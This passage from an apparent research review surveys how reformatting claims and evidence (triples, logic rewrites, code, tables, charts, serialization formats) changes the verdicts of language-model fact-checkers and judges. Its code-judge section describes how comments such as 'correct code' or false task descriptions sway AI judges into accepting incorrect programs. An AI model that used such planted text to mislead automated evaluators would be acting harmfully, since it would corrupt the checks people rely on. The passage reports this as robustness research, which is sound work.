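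*RefChecker* (2024) compared triples with sentences in a different way. It checked about 2,100 chatbot responses whole, sentence by sentence, or as triples, and counted a response as contradicted if any part of it was. Checking sentences improved the average score by 5 points over checking whole responses, and checking triples improved it by 10. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to each possible verdict.)

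Triples therefore did about 5 points better than sentences, but each triple was also a smaller claim. The Curie sentence becomes five triples, and a fact-checker may do better with five small claims than with one large one. To separate the effects of format and size, each triple would have to be compared with a sentence that states only the same fact.

The closest test is by Ieng and colleagues, who prompted models to judge the same candidate facts as triples and as sentences. Neither format gave better verdicts on every dataset, and careless conversion can change a fact's meaning. Such direct comparisons are very rare. An older study of a related question, *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023), found that plain triples worked better than generated sentences for retrieving relevant facts, but it used those triples as evidence,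 not as claims to judge.

There is therefore no good estimate of how often a current fact-checker would change its verdict between a triple and an equivalent sentence. There is also no clear reason to expect either format to work better in general. A triple states one fact with few extra words, while a sentence is closer to the text the model was trained on.

### Rewriting an argument by the rules of logic

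A logical formula can express "not", "if" and "every", which a simple triple can't. Logic also has exact rules for rewriting a formula as another that is true in the same circumstances. For example, "If it is raining, the ground is wet" can become "Either it is not raining or the ground is wet."

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to test six language models. In each problem, a model had to judge from some premises whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. The researchers started with a formal version of the problem, applied one of 20 kinds of change, and had a language model translate the result back into English. If the change preserved the logic, the answer should have stayed the same.

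They illustrate the changes with a simple argument: all social media applications have chat or video features, TikTok is a social media application, so TikTok has chat or video features. The rates below are averages over the six models.

| What changed | Example | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |
| Names | Replace "social media application" with "property P" | 33.1% |
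| Logical structure | Replace "if" with "either not … or" | 24.8% |
| Set of premises | Put the premises in another order | 16.3% |

The researchers generated 76,298 pairs of problems and tested a sample of 3,091. Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed its answer on 20.8% of the pairs, GPT-5.2 on 26.8% and DeepSeek Reasoner on 29.4%, with the other three models in between. Of the two models designed for reasoning, DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest rate and o4-mini had the second lowest, so designing a model for reasoning didn't reliably prevent it from changing its answers.

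This task resembles fact-checking with evidence, because the model decides whether some statements support another. However, the problems are puzzles that can take several steps to solve, so a model might understand both versions of a conclusion equally well and still make a mistake while working through one of them. The results therefore reflect reasoning as much as the ability to judge claims. They also don't show how a verifier judges a formula, because both versions were in English.

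Replacing names also changes a claim's meaning. "All social media applications have chat features" becomes "All objects with property P have property Q", which plays the same part in the argument but is a different claim. The logical answer should stay the same, but the model can no longer use what it knows about the words. In one case, a model correctly called a conclusion about text-summarizing software true, then answered "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful terms. Allen and colleagues would expect this kind of error from an obscure relation name.

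#### How many of the changes are real?

Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the 4,613 pairs on which answers had changed. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 in which the translation into English might have altered the logic. People checked those 54 and confirmed the problem in four. One other apparent change came from misreading a model's output. In total, five of the 360 reported changes, or about 1.4%, were false.

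The true rate of faulty translations could be higher, because people did not check the translations that GPT-5.4 had passed, and any faults it missed are not in the total. The audit also can't detect random changes in verdicts between runs. The researchers assumed that answers would be repeatable at temperature zero, but Ayyagari found that some judges change their verdicts at that setting, and DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini didn't allow it.

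Noise probably doesn't explain all the changed answers. Answers changed 16.3% of the time when the premises were rearranged or otherwise altered, and about twice as often when the conclusion or the names were different. If noise affected all four kinds of change equally, it could account for at most the 16.3%.

GPT-5.2's wrong answers were less stable than its right ones. It answered 73.3% of the original problems correctly, and 56.8% of pairs correctly in both versions, so it gave a different answer to 22% of the problems it had first answered correctly. The reported figures imply that it did so for 38% of the problems it had first answered wrongly. This difference would be expected if many of the changes occurred on problems that the model found difficult.

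#### Testing for noise and difficulty

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, ran a similar test and did measure noise. They gave models a set of facts, some rules and a statement to judge. They rewrote only the rules, so in fact-checking terms they changed the evidence but not the claim. Like Zhou and colleagues, they translated the rewritten text back into English.

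OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems after the problems were rewritten, about 20 percentage points more than when they were given the original problems twice. Accuracy also fell by as much as 20 points. Explaining the rewriting rules in the prompt made little difference. Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

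A model's answer may change because the rewritten problem is harder. For example, "It is not the case that she is not a student" is harder to follow than "She is a student". To investigate this, Liu and colleagues compared rewritten versions with each other. Qwen still gave different answers to 18–19% of the problems, compared with 2.6% when problems were repeated. Between two complex versions, 12.5% of o3's answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. Liu and colleagues argue that if difficulty caused the changes, most would go from right to wrong.

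That argument isn't conclusive. If two versions are equally hard, a model will make about as many mistakes on each, so when the mistakes fall on different problems, the changes will be nearly equal in both directions. The noise measurement is also inconclusive because it came from the original problems, and noise may be higher on the rewritten ones. Rewriting clearly affected the models' answers, but the experiment doesn't establish that they failed to recognize equivalent statements.

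Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy, LoGIST, which gives a model a description of a problem's logic along with the text. The description starts as a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that asks about facts in a fixed order and ends in "true" or "false". "If Ana is a student, she has a card" and "Either Ana is not a student or she has a card" produce the same diagram:

1. Is Ana a student? If not, the statement is true.
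2. If she is, does she have a card? The statement is true if she does and false if she doesn't.

LoGIST converts the diagram into a list of numbers that the language model uses as it reasons about the text. Because equivalent statements share a diagram, their wording should matter less. Liu and colleagues report that the method made models more consistent and helped them with logical forms absent from their training data.

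### Translating claims into formulas

The problems in that study came with formal versions, but a model would first have to translate an ordinary claim into one, and the translation can depend on the claim's wording.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, studied systems in which a language model translates a problem into formulas and a separate program, called a solver, works out the answer. The solver applies the same fixed rules regardless of style, but if the model translates "student" and "pupil" as two different symbols, the solver treats them as unrelated and can't connect the statements that contain them.

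The researchers made small changes to the wording of six sets of problems and had GPT-4 translate them. Replacing names with pronouns or indirect descriptions lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on average, using synonyms by 22, and changing the grammar, for example from active to passive, by 11. GPT-4 is an old model, so newer translators may do better. Li and colleagues improved results by having the model group expressions with the same meaning in a table and assign one symbol to each group.

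Moving the verdict from a language model to a solver therefore moves the sensitivity to form into the translation step, where a person can at least inspect the formula and see what went wrong.

### When rewriting improves the answer

A changed answer isn't always a worse one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, tested whether restating mathematics, logic and coding problems helped eight models solve them. They used three types of rewrite:

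- Decomposition lists the smaller goals that a problem involves.
- Typed reformulation presents the problem as a different kind of task, such as planning or verification.
- Concept reduction removes unnecessary detail and, in its strongest version, replaces prose with something closer to symbols.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrongly called a logical argument valid, but correctly called it invalid after the researchers restated the premises with explicit symbols. Unlike the studies by Zhou and Liu, this example compares prose with a more formal notation.

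Across 1,064 problems, the models solved 56.0% as originally written. For 83.6%, they solved either the original or at least one of the rewrites. This second figure assumes that someone can pick the successful version afterwards, and extra attempts alone would raise it. The researchers checked how much with GPT-4o-mini:

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Original, one attempt | 43.7% |
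| Original, six attempts | 54.8% |
| Original and five ordinary paraphrases | 60.3% |
| Original and a fixed set of the three types of rewrite | 76.0% |

Repetition explains part of the gain, but the three types of rewrite solved many more problems than repetition or paraphrasing did.

A verifier couldn't benefit in the same way, because nobody would know which of its verdicts was right. Counting a claim as correctly judged if any version of it gets the right verdict would also make almost any verifier look good. One that guessed "true" or "false" at random on six versions of a claim would be right at least once 98% of the time.

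When GPT-4o had to choose a rewrite in advance with no guidance, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the problems it decided to rewrite. Accuracy on the rewritten problems rose by 11.0 points when the model also had a guide to which rewrites had worked on earlier problems. It rewrote only about a fifth of the problems in this second test, so overall accuracy rose less, from 61.7% to 63.8%.

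The best choice depended on the problem. For problems that required choosing among options, decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 points, while typed reformulation lowered it by 23.6 points. Accuracy fell even though Zhang and colleagues counted the most successful version wherever there were several.

These results concern solving problems, not judging claims, but they still matter for interpreting a flip rate. If a verifier gives different verdicts on a sentence and a formula, the formula may have confused it, or may have made it easier to spot a mistake that was hard to see in the sentence. Determining which happened requires knowing the correct verdict.

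### Judging programs that look different

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of judging itself, using code, in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*. They gave judges a task description and a program, and asked whether the program did the task correctly. They used 200 tasks in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per task. They then changed the appearance of each program in six ways without changing what it did.

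The table shows how often GPT-4o called Python programs correct. A perfect judge would score 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the second.

| Change | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment saying the code is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment saying an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Variables renamed with 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
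| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| Comment saying a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| An unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% |

Most of the changes made GPT-4o more lenient or stricter towards both groups of programs. Its ability to tell the groups apart changed less. The gap between the two columns was 48 percentage points with no change and stayed between 43 and 51 points across the changes.

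Average accuracy hides most of the effect of misleading comments. The share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted fell by 24 percentage points, but its average accuracy on these programs fell only from 73.9% to 71.5% because it also rejected more incorrect programs.

The effects on other judges were similar, and sometimes larger. Adding the comment "correct code" raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1-70B accepted from 49.0% to 83.3%. Across judges and languages, misleading comments changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 points, comments about beginners by 5.6, new variable names by 4.3 and an unused function by 3.1. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. All of the judges are now old. The averages don't subtract noise, so the smallest effects are the least certain.

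Four of the six changes add a statement about the code, its author or its purpose. The program runs the same way, but the judge receives new information, some of it false. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), another study of code judges, also leaves the program unchanged and adds persuasive text, such as a confident explanation with a hidden error. These additions mainly test whether a judge believes the text accompanying an answer, rather than the effect of format.

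Replacing variable names with random ones is closer to a pure change of form. It made judges more lenient in about 80% of the comparisons, even though random names would make a program harder for a person to read. In further tests, one-letter names made Gemini 2.0 Flash stricter, while random names of two or more letters made it more lenient. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication.

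Obscure variable names are a different problem from obscure relation names. A variable can have any name, because the rest of the program determines what it does. In a triple, the relation's name expresses much of the claim's meaning, so the verifier can't tell what is being claimed if that name is replaced with random letters.

Adding one unused function had a mixed effect, but adding more made Gemini increasingly lenient. With eight, it accepted 89% of correct Python programs, up from 80%, and 53% of incorrect ones, up from 37%. The programs were also several times longer by then, so the effect could be due to length.

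#### Why writing tests did not solve the problem

Programmers usually check code by running it on examples with known answers. Moon and colleagues tried a version of this by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write tests before judging each Python program. The average effect of the six changes fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 points on incorrect ones.

The tests helped most against comments that misdescribed the task, reducing the loss of accuracy on correct programs from 10.8 to 3.3 points. The comment "correct code" still raised the judge's acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 without the tests. Writing tests also lowered the judge's accuracy on unchanged programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

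The benefit was probably limited because the judge had to imagine the result of each test. A comment that influences its view of a program can also influence its prediction of what the program will do. Running the tests would avoid this, because comments and variable names don't change the result. The tests could still be wrong or incomplete.

### Factual claims written as code

None of this shows how a fact-checker would respond to the Python version of the Curie claim. A judge of programs checks whether the code does what someone requested, while a fact-checker would have to decide whether the statement inside `assert` is true. Running the code wouldn't help, because Python has no built-in function called `shared_prize`. Someone would have to write that function and give it access to the facts, and its result could be wrong if those facts were wrong.

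No published experiment appears to have compared verifiers' verdicts on the same factual claims written as sentences and as code. The nearest evidence comes from Allen and colleagues, whose formulas look like function calls. GPT-4o successfully refuted formulas such as `Nonaddictive(valium)`, so current models can probably interpret simple claims in this form. This doesn't show that they would give the same verdicts on sentences, or that they would handle a longer program with loops, conditions and several variables.

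A test would also need to keep comments out of the code, because a note such as "verified" or "correct" could change the verdict even if rewriting the claim in Python did not.

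## Does it matter whether the evidence is text, a table or a chart?

The evidence for a claim can take different forms while the claim itself stays an ordinary sentence. A scientific paper may report the same results in a table and a chart, and an encyclopedia may state a fact in a paragraph and in a box beside it. If both forms contain the same facts, a fact-checker should reach the same verdict from either.

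### Tables and charts of the same results

Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Format Matters*, tested this with claims about scientific results. They found no suitable dataset that paired tables with charts of the same data, so they made two. For the first, they took 70 tables from computer science papers and drew each as four different charts. For the second, they took 76 charts, recovered the numbers behind each from its plotting code, and had researchers write one true and one false claim about each chart.

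Twelve models that accept both text and images then judged whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim. They received the tables as text and the charts as images. The claims stayed the same, except that a phrase like "Table 4" became "Figure 4". The scores below are macro-F1, on which random guessing would get about 50.

| Model | First dataset: table | First dataset: charts | Second dataset: table | Second dataset: chart |
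|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 86.2 | 67.6 | 93.0 | 86.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 56.7 | 33.4 | 61.4 | 33.3 |

In each dataset, 11 of the 12 models scored higher with tables. For the first three models in the table, the gap was 18 to 20 points in the first dataset but 2 to 6 in the second. All 12 are open models that newer ones have replaced.

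Some of the lowest scores probably have causes other than misread charts. LLaVA-v1.6-34B had probably stopped distinguishing between claims in the second dataset, since a model that gave every claim there the same verdict would score exactly 33.3. The smallest model, InternVL3-1B, scored only 18.0 with charts, probably because many of its answers contained no readable verdict.

Giving a model both the table and the chart changed the scores, even though the combination added no new facts. In the first dataset, InternVL3-38B's score rose from 82.4 with the table alone to 88.8 with both, while LLaVA-v1.6-34B's fell from 56.7 to 37.1.

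Ho and colleagues don't report flip rates, but they do report how closely each model's results with tables and charts correlate. These figures appear to compare the verdicts themselves, since the correlation is undefined for LLaVA-v1.6-34B in the second dataset, as it would be if the verdicts never varied. If a model uses both labels equally often, the correlation r equals the share of verdicts that match minus the share that differ, which gives a flip rate of

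> f = (1 − r)/2

For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, r was 0.81 in the second dataset, which implies that about 10% of its verdicts changed between table and chart. In the first dataset, r ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 depending on the kind of chart, which implies that 28% to 37% changed. These estimates are rough and include noise, because Ho and colleagues did not measure a noise floor.

### What a chart leaves out

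A chart may be less precise than the table behind it. A table can give two scores as 71.2 and 71.3. On a chart 400 pixels tall with an axis from 0 to 100, each pixel represents a quarter of a point, so the two bars may be the same height. Unless the chart also prints the numbers, nobody could use it to check a claim that one method beat the other by 0.1 points. The right verdict would be "not enough information", but the models in this experiment couldn't choose that option.

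But lost precision doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. Two master's students checked 50 claims from the first dataset, apparently one using the tables and the other using the charts. The one with tables scored 94.0 and the one with charts scored 96.0. The charts therefore contained enough information to settle nearly all of these claims, though a test with one person per format can't rule out a small difference.

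The two datasets may differ because of how their claims originated. In the second, people wrote the claims while looking at the chart, so they may have chosen claims that a reader could check from it. The claims in the first dataset were about tables, and a program drew the charts later. Chart style made little difference on average, with the 12 models scoring 53.0 on plain bar charts and 50.4 on bar charts with patterns instead of colours.

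A picture of a table keeps every number, so a drop in accuracy when it replaces the text points to difficulty with images rather than lost precision. In *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about tables from mobile network standards. When they replaced a table's text with a picture of the table, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 77.2%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model fell from 81.0% to 53.8%.

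Some models don't have that difficulty. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), two newer models, Qwen 3.5-9B and GLM-4.6V, did about as well or better at answering questions when they were given tables as compressed pictures instead of Markdown. Their scores with pictures ranged from 0.7 percentage points lower to 8.5 points higher. The method also included a step to identify the relevant tables, so the pictures may not account for the whole gain. Other models did better with Markdown.

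Leading models still struggled with dense charts in early 2026. *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) tested AI agents on questions about almost a century of US Treasury reports. The agents often failed to read exact values from financial charts, and models had trouble with tasks such as counting the peaks in a line.

### When sources in different formats disagree

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, studied a different situation, in which a model receives two contradictory sources. They took 4,000 factual claims from a public dataset, each with three conflicting claims and a passage supporting every version, which gave them 12,000 pairs of conflicting passages. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote some of the passages as tables, triples or infoboxes, the boxes of labelled facts found beside Wikipedia articles. People checked 5% of the rewrites and found that 98.7% of those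 preserved the facts.

To reduce the influence of what a model already knew, Liu and colleagues asked it each question 16 times without any sources, and kept only the questions for which it never gave the factual answer. They also randomized the order of the sources. They tested ten models, most of them small and all now old, and sorted the answers into those that followed source A, those that followed source B and those that presented both. Two measures summarize the results:

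> share of answers presenting both = both / (A + B + both)
>
> preference for A = A / (A + B)

Only 3% to 24% of answers presented both claims when the two sources had different formats, compared with 28% to 53% when both had the same structured format. The share was also higher when both sources were plain text. This could matter in tasks like the one in *Beyond Questions*, where a verifier has to leave a claim open if the evidence conflicts. A verifier that overlooked one source because of its format would wrongly return "supported" or "refuted".

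In the main test, models that followed only one source tended to favour text and triples over tables and infoboxes. But GPT-4o-mini had been free to decide how many facts to include in each rewrite, so the formats may have differed in content. When Liu and colleagues gave each structured source the same facts as the text it competed with, the order changed:

| Structured source | How often models chose it over text |
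|---|---|
| Table | 39.8% |
| Triples | 33.6% |
| Infobox | 23.5% |

Text still ranked first in every case, but tables now ranked second. Tables may therefore have ranked low in the main test as much because of their content as because of their layout.

Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of information by writing structured sources with 4, 8 or 12 entries. When two sources had the same format, models favoured the one with more entries. They also chose a structured source over text more often when it had more entries. That preference may be reasonable when the extra entries support the claim, but it is harder to defend if they are only other facts about the same subject.

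In another test, they replaced brackets, colons and separators with other characters or blanks, leaving the facts unchanged. Models preferred the intact version, and they chose text over damaged sources much more often than over intact ones. Replacing 45% of these marks had nearly as much effect as replacing 90%. A verifier could therefore discount a correct table because a faulty conversion had dropped some of its vertical bars. But losing enough marks may also make it unclear which value belongs to which label, so some of the effect could reflect real ambiguity.

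#### The link with attention

A language model's attention mechanism determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Liu and colleagues compared how much attention three of the models gave each source. The more unequal the attention, the less often the answer presented both claims (rank correlations of −0.31, −0.37 and −0.54). But when a model followed only one source, that source had received less attention than the other in 82% of cases, so high attention to a source doesn't mean the model will accept its claim.

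They then adjusted the models' attention so that both sources received equal shares. For example, if one source received 0.3 of the total and the other 0.1, they scaled both to 0.2. All three models then presented both claims more often, for every pair of formats. But when a model still chose one side, its preference for particular formats hardly changed. Unequal attention seems to be part of the reason models overlook a conflict, but not the main reason they prefer text.

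#### A preference is not a changed verdict

A model's preference between conflicting sources doesn't show how it would judge a claim from one source alone. Suppose a table gives Becquerel half of the 1903 prize and a passage gives him a third. A model might follow the passage when it has both, yet judge every claim correctly when it has only the table.

Conversely, a model could misread tables without trusting them any less than text. So Liu and colleagues' experiment can't show how often a verdict would change if the only source were rewritten as a table, nor can Ho and colleagues' experiment show which source a model would follow when sources conflict.

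### One table in four text formats

Even when the evidence stays a table, there are several ways to write it out as text, a step known as serialization. The official shares of the 1903 physics prize make a table with three rows. In Markdown:

```
| Laureate | Share |
|---|---|
| Henri Becquerel | 1/2 |
| Pierre Curie | 1/4 |
| Marie Curie | 1/4 |
```

In HTML, the language of web pages:

```html
<table>
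<tr><th>Laureate</th><th>Share</th></tr>
<tr><td>Henri Becquerel</td><td>1/2</td></tr>
<tr><td>Pierre Curie</td><td>1/4</td></tr>
<tr><td>Marie Curie</td><td>1/4</td></tr>
</table>
```

In JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data:

```json
[
  {"Laureate": "Henri Becquerel", "Share": "1/2"},
  {"Laureate": "Pierre Curie", "Share": "1/4"},
  {"Laureate": "Marie Curie", "Share": "1/4"}
]
```

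And in CSV, which separates values with commas:

```
Laureate,Share
Henri Becquerel,1/2
Pierre Curie,1/4
Marie Curie,1/4
```

All four formats contain the same facts. JSON repeats the column name beside every value, so a model doesn't have to look back to the heading. HTML puts tags around every cell, which makes it long but lets it represent complex tables, such as one with a heading that covers two columns. Standard Markdown and CSV can't mark such a heading, so converting the table to either format may lose which columns the heading covers.

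#### Small differences on average

In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) compared six text formats using 1,089 artificial tables and 4,356 questions. One format was LTEM, their extension of Markdown, which can mark merged cells. The table shows the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the average table length in tokens.

| Format | Correct answers | Tokens per table |
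|---|---|---|
| LTEM | 81.3% | 228 |
| HTML | 81.2% | 392 |
| MultiMarkdown | 81.0% | 215 |
| Markdown | 81.0% | 217 |
| CSV | 80.8% | 149 |
| LaTeX | 77.7% | 227 |

Five of the six formats scored within half a percentage point of each other, even though about 60% of the tables had merged cells or other features that Markdown and CSV can't represent. LaTeX, a typesetting language common in science, scored 3.5 points below HTML. Extra invalid answers could account for about 2.5 of those points, since 2.67% of answers were invalid with LaTeX, compared with 0.15% or less with the other formats. One model, Qwen3-235B, was especially sensitive to LaTeX.

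The questions may have been too easy to reveal other differences. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if two small models both agreed with the answer GPT-5-mini had generated, which would remove many of the harder questions. On HiTab, a set of real tables with complex headings, average accuracy was only about 29%, and the formats ranked differently. HTML scored 29.5%, LaTeX 29.2% and LTEM 28.9%, so the format that did worst on the artificial tables scored almost as high as the best format here.

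#### The best format depends on the model

*TeleTables* reports results for each model on 500 questions. Ezzakri and colleagues had each model answer every question 16 times and took its most common answer, which removes much of the random variation in the answers.

| Model | HTML | JSON | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
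| Gemma 27B | 81.0% | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 79.8% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

HTML was best for most models, but the two Llama models did slightly better with Markdown. Most gaps were no more than 2 points, or ten questions out of 500. Llama 3.1-8B gained more from seeing the same table twice, in JSON and in Markdown, which raised its accuracy to 62.6%. Without a test that repeats the table in a single format, we can't tell whether the gain came from the second format or just from the repetition.

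*OfficeQA Pro* compared HTML with Markdown using 11 newer models, each working as an agent that searched the Treasury reports. Seven models did better with HTML, three did better with Markdown, and one did equally well with both. But average accuracy across all 11 was slightly higher with Markdown (43.5%, compared with 43.1% for HTML), because Claude Opus 4.5 answered 55.6% of questions correctly with Markdown and only 46.6% with HTML. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, did slightly better with HTML (57.1%) than with Markdown (55.6%).

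The benchmark has 133 questions, so the 9-point gap for Opus 4.5 is 12 questions and the 1.5-point gap for Opus 4.6 is two. The agents could take up to 200 steps per question, and a different choice early in the search could lead to a different answer. The comparison doesn't measure how much scores vary between repeated runs with the same format, so these results don't establish that Opus 4.5 reads Markdown tables better.

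Other studies rank the formats differently. In *TQA-Bench* (2024), which tested models on questions about several tables at once, almost every model did best with Markdown and worst with JSON. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* found at most a 1.2-point difference between Markdown and HTML on one dataset, while on another Markdown ranged from 0.5 points worse than HTML to 4.7 points better. No text format is reliably the best, and with most recent models the choice seems to matter little on average.

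Errors in extracting a table can matter much more. *OfficeQA Pro* also compared three programs that convert scanned pages into text. The same three agents averaged 50.4% accuracy with the best program, 38.4% with the second and 31.1% with the third. Common conversion errors included misread numbers and shifted columns. These errors change the evidence itself, so a different verdict may be correct for the table the verifier was given.

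#### From answers to verdicts

All these comparisons of text formats measured question answering, not claim verification. *Format Matters* tested verification, but it compared text tables with charts, not one text format with another.

A model can misread a table and still reach the right verdict. If it misreads Becquerel's share as a third, it will get a question about his share wrong. But it could still correctly accept the claim that he received more than Marie Curie, since a third is more than a quarter. Changing the serialization could therefore affect verdicts less often than it affects answers, especially for claims that only compare values.

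Average error rates can also be similar across formats even when many individual answers change. Qwen3-32B's error rates on *TeleTables* were 8.0% with HTML and 9.6% with Markdown, which would fit a flip rate anywhere from 1.6% to 17.6%. Comparing the individual answers would give the actual rate, and agreement across formats might also indicate how far to trust an answer.

### Knowledge-graph triples as evidence

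Triples can be evidence as well as claims. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, had two models judge 300 claims, first from the claim alone and then with relevant triples from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph. The claims came from *FactKG* (2023), a set of about 108,000 claims labelled as supported or refuted by that graph. A university page on the project, RPI's *Ankit Upadhyay*, gives the accuracy in each condition:

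| Model | Claim alone | Claim with triples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.67% | 84.33% | 12.67 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.67% | 84.00% | 9.33 points |

These gains are 38 and 28 more correct verdicts out of 300. The comparison was between having evidence and having none, so it doesn't show that triples are a better format than prose. The models with triples were also told to reason step by step and cite the triples they used, so some of the improvement may come from those instructions. A test of format would also have the models judge the claims using the same facts written as sentences, under the same instructions.

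Testing the verifier with no evidence, with the facts as sentences, and with the facts as triples could separate the effect of the information from the effect of its format. If accuracy were 72%, 83% and 84% respectively, the information would account for 11 points of the 12-point gain and the triple format for 1. If accuracy with sentences were 88% instead, triples would still improve on no evidence by 12 points, but their format would reduce accuracy by 4 points compared with sentences.

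Other results from Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the selection of triples greatly affects accuracy. Verifiers trained on this kind of evidence were 52.70% accurate when it was unfiltered and often too long for the model, so that part of it was cut off. Selecting triples by matching words raised accuracy to 77.54%, and having GPT-4.1-mini select them raised it to 78.85%. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting the evidence within the model's length limit.

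A longer format could cause a similar loss even if it is no harder to understand. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the same table took 149 tokens on average in CSV and 392 in HTML. If a verifier has a fixed limit on the length of evidence, switching to HTML could push the decisive row past that limit, and the verdict might change because the row was missing.

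## Why does format affect the verdict at all?

The Curie sentence and the Curie table state the same fact, as a person reading both can recognize, but a language model receives different characters for each. That difference can influence its verdict at several points.

### From text to verdict

A model first splits its input into tokens. Changing the layout can change the tokens even if the words stay the same, because an extra space or a capital letter can alter how a word is split. The model then represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the model updates in turn.

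In each layer, a token's activations can depend on those of earlier tokens but not later ones, so the order of the facts matters. In the Curie sentence, the word "shared" comes right after "Marie Curie". In the table, the heading "Shared by" comes before all three names and is separated from them by other cells, so the model has to match each cell to its heading.

Liu and Chu (2026) explain in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* that, after the last layer, the model uses the activations at the final position to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A verifier's verdict may depend on whether "true" or "false" is more probable. Format can interfere here too, for instance if a claim written in Python leads the verifier to comment on the code instead of giving a verdict. If the verifier reasons in writing first, one different word early on can also change the course of its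 reasoning.

Whether a small disturbance changes the verdict depends on how close the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" were. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.55 and "false" 0.45, so the log-odds of "true" are ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2. A format change that lowers the log-odds by 0.5 would reduce the probability of "true" to 0.43 and change the verdict. The same disturbance would reduce a probability of 0.99 only to 0.98, leaving the verdict unchanged.

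Small changes in spacing can have large effects on a model's activations. *TokDrift* (2025) compared the activations of the model Qwen-32B before and after spacing changes in code. Most layouts of a program are equivalent, but some changes made the activations in the middle layers quite dissimilar. Models were also most sensitive to those changes.

### Tracing an effect from layout to answer

Kang and colleagues tried to trace this process from start to finish. They varied whether labels such as "Question:" had a space before them, were in capitals and had a space after the colon. This gave eight layouts, and the question itself never changed. The tasks covered common sense, science, school mathematics and law, and also included 100 true-or-false statements, of which they used 80 for testing.

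The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows how often some of them changed their answer to a true-or-false statement in at least one of the eight layouts when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 2% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 10% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | not tested | 48% |

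Of the three people who took the same test, only one was often inconsistent, and that person was even less consistent when the layout stayed the same. Kang and colleagues don't report repeating the test on the models with the layout unchanged. They relied on the equivalent of temperature zero, which doesn't guarantee identical answers. GPT-4o's 6% is only about five statements, and some of those changes could be noise.

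Changing any one of the three label features caused about the same inconsistency on average (10% or 11%), and which one mattered most depended on the task, the model and the style of prompt. GPT-4o changed its answer on 7% of commonsense questions with eight layouts and on 15% with 32, which included bulleted lists and indented text. More layouts also give a model more chances to change its answer, so the increase doesn't show that bullets are more disruptive.

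To find out where the inconsistency came from, Kang and colleagues compared three quantities for each pair of layouts. Format distance is the number of label features that differ, from one to three. Activation distance is how far apart the activations are at the end of the prompt. The last quantity is how often the two layouts get the same answer. The results for Llama 3.1-8B were:

| Relation | Rank correlation |
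|---|---|
| Format distance and activation distance | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| Activation distance and agreement between answers | −0.31 to −0.64 |
| Format distance and agreement between answers | −0.40 or stronger in 12 of 17 settings |

Layouts that differed more produced activations that were further apart, and answers agreed less often as that distance grew. Kang and colleagues conclude that form and meaning are entangled in the model's activations.

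Correlations can't establish that the measured distance between activations causes the answers to change. A model's answer depends on its activations, so layout must affect the answer through them. But much of the measured distance could reflect the layout without affecting the answer, while only a small part changes it. The correlations involving activations also come from whichever layer gave the strongest one, which makes them look stronger than they would if the layer had been chosen in advance. They are also based on only 28 pairs, since there are eight layouts.

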